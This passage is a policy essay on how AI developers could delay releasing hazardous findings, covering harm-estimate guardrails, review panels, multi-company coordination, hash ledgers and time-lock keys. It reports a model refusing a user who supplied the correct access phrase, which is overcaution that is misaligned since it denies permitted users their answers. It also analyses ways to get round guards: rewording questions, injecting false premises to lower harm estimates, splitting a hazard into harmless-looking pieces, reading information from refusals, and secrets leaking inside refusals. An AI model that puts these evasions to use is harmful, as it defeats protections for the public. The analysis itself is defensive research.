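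The time between reviews should depend on how quickly the situation can change. If competing models are about eight months behind, an annual review could come four months too late, while a review every three months would give the holder a chance to respond. News that someone else has found the answer should trigger an immediate review but not automatic publication, because most people who would misuse the answer may still be unable to get it after one laboratory finds it.

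The panel would also need the power to rule that a hold has become permanent. If vaccine developers have given up, renewing the hold every three months keeps users waiting for an answer that nobody intends to release. The holder should then refuse openly, so that researchers counting on the answer can look for another way to do their work.

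## Whether an AI system can apply a delay

A software embargo usually covers one flaw with a reference number, and the few people who know about it have agreed to keep it secret. An AI system has to withhold a finding from users who have made no such agreement, and thousands of them may ask for it in different words. Deadlines and review panels achieve little if the system refuses one wording of a request but answers another.

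### Six steps and who can take them

The most developed design to try on this problem is the Scientist AI proposal, in which a system without goals checks outputs for harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) splits this system into a predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, and a scaffold, the ordinary program code around it that determines what to release. The predictor is stateless, meaning it keeps no record of earlier questions. The scaffold or people must handle anything that needs memory or action.

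| Step | What the predictor can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the finding | Estimate the probability that an answer reveals something on a list | Keep the list |
| Record the hold | Nothing | Store the date, the reason and the person responsible |
| Estimate the harm | Give an estimate for a stated set of countermeasures | Find out which countermeasures people are using today |
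| Notify defenders | Suggest who could help | Contact them, or decide whom to trust |
| Recheck | Answer the same question with new information | Remember that a review is due |
| Release | Compare the estimate with the threshold | Take responsibility, or find the people who asked |

Recognising that two descriptions concern the same thing is hard even in software. Many of the flaws that Anthropic (2026) reported to maintainers turned out to be duplicates of its other findings, even though each flaw had a location in a particular program. Questions about a chemical process are harder to match because they have no such location, and two questions about the same process may share no words.

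Some policies also cannot be enforced perfectly, even in principle. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for a ban on every program that behaves like a withheld exploit, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically. A guard that caught every forbidden program would have to block infinitely many harmless ones. The proof assumes a model that can write text of any length, and it gives no error rates, so it leaves open how good an imperfect guard could be.

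If 10,000 questions a month bear on the finding and a guard misses one in 1,000, about ten answers will get out in the first month. For a 90% chance of a month without leaks, the guard could miss no more than about one in 95,000 questions. Most of those ten answers would probably go to people who mean no harm, so the guard may still be worth having. But an attacker who suspects there is something to find will keep rewording the question.

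The record of holds is a list of dangerous findings. The company cannot make it completely inaccessible, because the guard must use some version of it to recognise reworded requests for those findings. The company could give the guard a broad description of each finding and store the full answer elsewhere, but the guard would then block more harmless questions.

Release should not depend on a chatbot's judgement of whether its instructions still apply. In one test in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), GPT-4o had instructions to reveal the subject of a symposium to anyone who gave the right access phrase, but it refused a user who gave the phrase. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but the problem is easy to fix, since the scaffold can remove a finding from the list and stop the guard from blocking it.

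*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects to using Scientist AI as an outside filter, arguing that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system. If the filter has to be as capable as the system it guards, as Bengio and colleagues accept, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system. It is also unclear why Scientist AI's answers would need a second check if it is trustworthy.

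Delayed release is a reason for that second check. An honest system without goals would give an attacker an honest and dangerous answer, so a company that used only Scientist AI would still have to decide which answers to hold. The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues concerns predictors that could cause harm only through many coordinated errors, and it excludes deliberate misuse by people. A predictor that gives an attacker a single correct answer makes no error, except perhaps in the harm estimate.

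### An estimate that depends on the date

The 2026 design's measure of harm is poorly suited to delayed release. Its guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount α or more. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. When p is small, the rule in effect limits the factor by which an answer can multiply the probability of harm, whatever that probability was to begin with.

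A hazard might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster if the system does not answer and a 1 in 500 chance if it does. Answering multiplies the risk by twenty, which raises the log-odds by about 3.0. A vaccine that prevents 99% of such disasters cuts both risks, to 1 in a million and 1 in 50,000, but answering still raises the log-odds by about 3.0. With α set at 1, the system would never release the answer, even though the vaccine had cut the risk a hundredfold.

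Bengio and colleagues replace extremely small probabilities with a floor value to avoid infinite log-odds. If the floor were 1 in 10,000, both figures after vaccination would count as 1 in 10,000, so the rise would be zero and the system would answer. It is simpler to return to the plain probability threshold in their original 2025 plan and ask for a new estimate whenever the countermeasures change.

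The invented figures below show how a threshold of 1 in 10,000 applies to one answer. The answer describes a kind of redesigned toxin that DNA manufacturers' screening software misses.

| Date | Situation | Harm estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | No screening software detects the toxin | 1 in 400 | Hold |
| July, year 1 | Manufacturers with half the market have installed a patch | 1 in 600 | Hold |
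| January, year 2 | Nearly all manufacturers have installed it | 1 in 20,000 | Release |
| September, year 2 | New design tools produce versions that evade the patch | 1 in 2,000 | Hold |

Covering half the market lowers the estimate by only a third, because an attacker can look for a manufacturer without the patch.

A predictor whose information ended in January of year 1 would still estimate 1 in 400 a year later, so the answer would come out late or never. If its information ended in January of year 2, it would still estimate 1 in 20,000 that September and would release the answer when the danger was ten times its estimate. Bengio and colleagues train their predictor on a fixed set of data, so only a newly trained predictor can take later events into account. If a company trained a new one each year, with data already six months old at launch, the predictor's information would be 6 to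 18 months out of date.

The company could avoid retraining by putting current facts into the question, for example by asking for the probability of harm given that 95% of manufacturers have installed the patch. The estimate is then only as good as those facts. A user might write "assume that everyone is vaccinated" to lower the estimate, so the scaffold must take its facts from an official register and ignore the user's version. A company selling a countermeasure may also exaggerate how many people have it. Because the 2026 design stores most statements as claims by a named source on a given date, the predictor could learn to give a manufacturer's claim less weight than an inspector's.

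Good information in January of year 2 would not have made release safe in this example, because nobody could take the answer back in September. The estimate has to cover the whole period in which the answer could do harm. If there was an even chance that new tools would defeat the patch, averaging the last two estimates gives about 1 in 3,600, well above the threshold. That possibility is realistic, because the Paraphrase Project's team expects its own patches to weaken in this way.

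Nobody has tested how well an AI system can estimate such probabilities. The nearest evidence is an Anthropic dashboard that compares Claude's severity ratings for 1,868 software flaws with those of the outside security firms Anthropic engaged. The ratings matched exactly for 88% of the flaws. Agreement was much lower at the top of the scale, where a decision to hold would matter most. Of the 302 flaws Claude rated critical, the firms confirmed only 170 (56%) and rated the rest lower. Claude missed few of the worst flaws, as the firms rated 189 critical in total. A guard with this pattern of errors would wrongly hold answers more often than it would wrongly release them. But the harm estimate also depends on a guess about who will exploit a flaw, which a severity rating does not require.

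The 2026 rule also treats silence as the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where silence carries its own risk need a separate analysis. Delayed release is such a case whenever a doctor or vaccine developer needs the answer.

### What a refusal gives away

A refusal can reveal exactly what it is meant to protect. Researchers in database privacy illustrate this with a system that refuses a question only when the answer would expose someone's private figure. In their example, three employees took a total of 15 days of sick leave. A user who knows the total asks for the highest individual figure, and the system refuses. The system would have answered if the highest figure were eight, because that would not show whose it was. Only a highest figure of five would expose anyone, because all three employees must then have taken five days. The user can therefore infer each employee's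 figure from the refusal.

An attacker could use an AI system's holds in the same way. An attacker with 1,000 promising ideas could ask about all of them in an afternoon, and if the system withheld only one answer, that would identify the dangerous idea. "Not yet" reveals more than "no" because it implies that an answer exists and that somebody expects to find a protection against it. Nick Bostrom observes in *Information Hazards* (2011) that merely showing a thing to be possible can encourage others to attempt it. He calls the risk of drawing attention to a potent idea, even one already published, an "attention hazard".

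The remedy for databases is to decide whether to refuse a question based only on the question and what the user already knows, not on the hidden figures. An AI system could likewise refuse a whole class of questions, whether or not it has a hazardous answer to any of them. If it withheld 100 of the 1,000 answers and only one was hazardous, the attacker would have 100 ideas left to investigate, but legitimate users would lose 99 harmless answers. A delay, unlike a permanent refusal, makes that loss temporary. But the system has to release the whole class at once, because if it released the harmless answers first, the attacker could identify the hazardous one by seeing which question was still blocked.

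Using one message for delays and permanent refusals reveals less, but it also keeps honest users from planning. A researcher deserves to know whether to wait or try another method. The company could privately tell users backed by a recognised institution whether an answer is delayed or refused, vetting them as IBBIS vets applicants for withheld protein data, and give everyone else the single message.

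The wording of a refusal can also reveal what the model is trying to withhold. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes 895 trials in which someone tried to extract a protected value that the model had already seen. The value appeared in 52 final answers, 27 of which were refusals that quoted the value while declining to give it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. The models avoided the word so strongly that a second model, shown two stories, could match the secret to the right one more often than chance. Within two families of models, the larger ones leaked much more.

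The leak disappeared in short texts such as jokes, so a one-line refusal is probably safe, but a long, considerate explanation of why the user must wait may not be. An even safer design has the scaffold send a fixed sentence and keeps the withheld answer from the model that talks to the user.

### Harmless pieces and published weights

A user may be able to get a hazardous answer by asking for its parts separately. Suppose a procedure has ten parts and is useless without all of them. The harm estimate for each of the first nine questions is close to zero, and the guard can detect the danger of the tenth only if it has the other nine. The scaffold can add the user's past questions to the predictor's input, which requires the company to store them. The user can still split the questions among several accounts or several companies' systems.

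Small risks also add up across unrelated answers. A thousand answers, each with an estimated 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to harm, would all pass a threshold of 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one leads to harm is about 5% if the risks are independent. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the system's whole deployment and make the additional assumption that answers which pass individually will together stay within it. An operator could instead set a yearly limit on total risk and count the estimated risk of every released answer toward it.

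Delay works better against the problem of pieces than one might expect when the finding is new. Most of the ten parts will already be in textbooks, and withholding them would protect nobody. An attacker cannot look up the part that an AI system has just discovered, so the company needs to withhold only that part and anything that would let someone deduce it. If all of a hazard's parts are public, the company can delay only its help with putting them together, which a capable open-weight model can also provide.

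Since users of a published model can ignore an embargo, any delay has to come before publication. The developer would search the model for hazardous answers, tell defenders what it found, and release the weights once protection was deployed. This would be a staged release of the whole model, and the developer would find only the hazards it thought to look for.

### Several companies with one finding

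A developer that judges its own holds can profit from releasing an answer too early or holding it too long. Early release pleases customers and stops them from going to a competitor. Holding the answer longer lets the company keep a valuable result for itself or sell early access to it. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to make its choices by explicit, audited criteria, which would make it harder to make exceptions for a favoured customer. But the auditor has to be independent, and the company still chooses the threshold.

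Honest companies would also release too much if each decided alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the step with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Whether anyone takes the step therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be too high. The paper calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

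Suppose several AI companies hold a hazardous finding, and publishing it would be harmful on balance, by an amount equal to one standard deviation of the companies' errors in judging this. One company alone has a 16% chance of misjudging the harm and publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50% with four companies, 58% with five and 82% with ten. If five companies reconsidered every three months and made independent errors each time, the chance within a year would be 97%. That figure is an upper limit, because a company would repeat many of its old errors, but frequent review by several companies still makes publication more likely.

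Companies set different limits on what their models will answer. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined scenarios on which models had disagreed strongly. OpenAI's o3 refused risky requests outright much more often than the other models, while Claude 4 Opus was especially likely to refuse biological questions because of extra filters. These were the models' routine responses, not a company's considered view of one finding. But an attacker refused by one company's model can try another's, so the most permissive company determines the level of protection.

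Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to lift the curse, and each meets a difficulty here:

- The companies could share their evidence and reasoning. But when the dispute is about whether to disclose something, sharing it may be the very hazard in question.
- Each company could allow for the curse and publish only if its estimate is well above zero. In one version of the model, where the true value is as uncertain as the companies' errors are large, the best margin is 0.54 standard deviations for two holders and 1 for four. A company would have to know how many others hold the finding.
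- The companies could let the group decide, by a vote or by following an institution. With five companies and the same 16% chance of error, a majority would wrongly favour publication only about 3% of the time.

Voting comes close to the best possible result in the model, but it depends on companies making independent errors. Companies that train similar systems on similar data will make similar mistakes, which makes a lone dissenter less likely and a vote less informative. A coordinator would also have to discover that two companies hold the same finding, which brings back the problem of recognition.

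The curse works in reverse when any member can block a step. If publication were beneficial by the same margin but required the consent of all five companies, at least one would veto it 58% of the time. A panel that must agree unanimously to release an answer would therefore hold too many answers for too long.

Some people doubt that the unilateralist's curse is harmful. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, arguing that nuclear secrecy did more harm than the information would. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour conformity, and a forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites that admission against them. They reply that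 people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones, and that strong pressure to conform may have made past societies too cautious for other reasons.

The historical objection has some force against needlessly long holds. In the botulinum case, the FDA, as a second holder, consulted the CDC and then ended a delay that probably no longer served its purpose. The objection is much weaker for a finding that could start a pandemic, because a single misjudgement cannot be corrected and harms people who had no say in it.

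### Checking later what a company held

Outsiders cannot judge a hold they don't know about, but a company can use a hash commitment to put a finding on record without revealing it. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces an entirely different string, and nobody has a practical way to recover the document from the string or to write another document with the same string. The company publishes the string now and the document later, and anyone can then rerun the function to check that they match.

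On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's ledger listed 7,349 such hashes, each covering one software flaw. The hashed document includes the flaw's location, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time. Before anyone tells the maintainer about the flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. After the report goes out, the ledger adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery, and it names the project only when the disclosure window closes. Because the hash is published first, the company cannot quietly rewrite a finding later to make an old decision look better.

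The hash does not prove the date beside it. Anthropic says the date comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants proof has to keep a copy of the ledger, which shows that the entry existed by the day they copied it. An independent timestamping service would show this more reliably.

A ledger also cannot show what the company left out, such as a finding it never hashed or one it described to a customer before recording it. If Anthropic withdraws a commitment before revealing the flaw, the ledger keeps only the hash, the date and a note of the withdrawal, so outsiders cannot see what the finding was. Most withdrawals are presumably honest, because correcting a detail creates a new hash and a new entry. But outsiders cannot distinguish a corrected error from a finding the company decided to hide, although an auditor with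 access to the documents could.

Scientific answers raise two further problems. If the hashed document contained only the name of a chemical, an attacker could hash the name of every known chemical and look for a match, so the company should add a long random string before hashing. A ledger also shows how many findings there are. An attacker would learn almost nothing from one more entry among 7,349 software flaws, but the first entry in a ledger of biological hazards would reveal that one had been found. To make this less revealing, a company could put all subjects in one ledger and publish only the hashes until release.

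### Locks that open by themselves

Time-lock encryption, unlike a hash commitment, ensures release by publishing the answer in a locked form that can be opened later without further action by the publisher. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a puzzle that requires a computer to square a number repeatedly. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers does not help, and the number of squarings sets the delay. The timing is approximate. Rivest published a puzzle in 1999 that he expected to take about 35 years to solve, but Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after three and a half years of computing.

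A newer method relies on a group of organisations that jointly publish a fresh digital signature every few seconds. A sender can lock a file so that only the signature due at a chosen future time will open it. The timing is much more precise, but enough members acting together could open the file early, and if the group disbanded before the chosen time, the file would stay locked.

Both methods would stop a company from extending a hold, whether for commercial reasons or for a good reason. Once people have copies of the locked file, it opens on the chosen date even if the vaccine is two years late, and no panel can intervene. Time-lock encryption is the strictest form of a fixed deadline, so it suits only findings that a company would publish on a known date in any case, such as most software flaws.

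The company could instead encrypt the answer and divide the key among five trustees, so that any three of them can open it. Unlike a timer, the trustees can wait for a countermeasure, and the company cannot hold the answer back once three of them agree to release it. If each trustee independently had a 16% chance of wrongly favouring release, at least three of the five would do so about 3% of the time. The trustees would have to be people the company does not pay and cannot replace.
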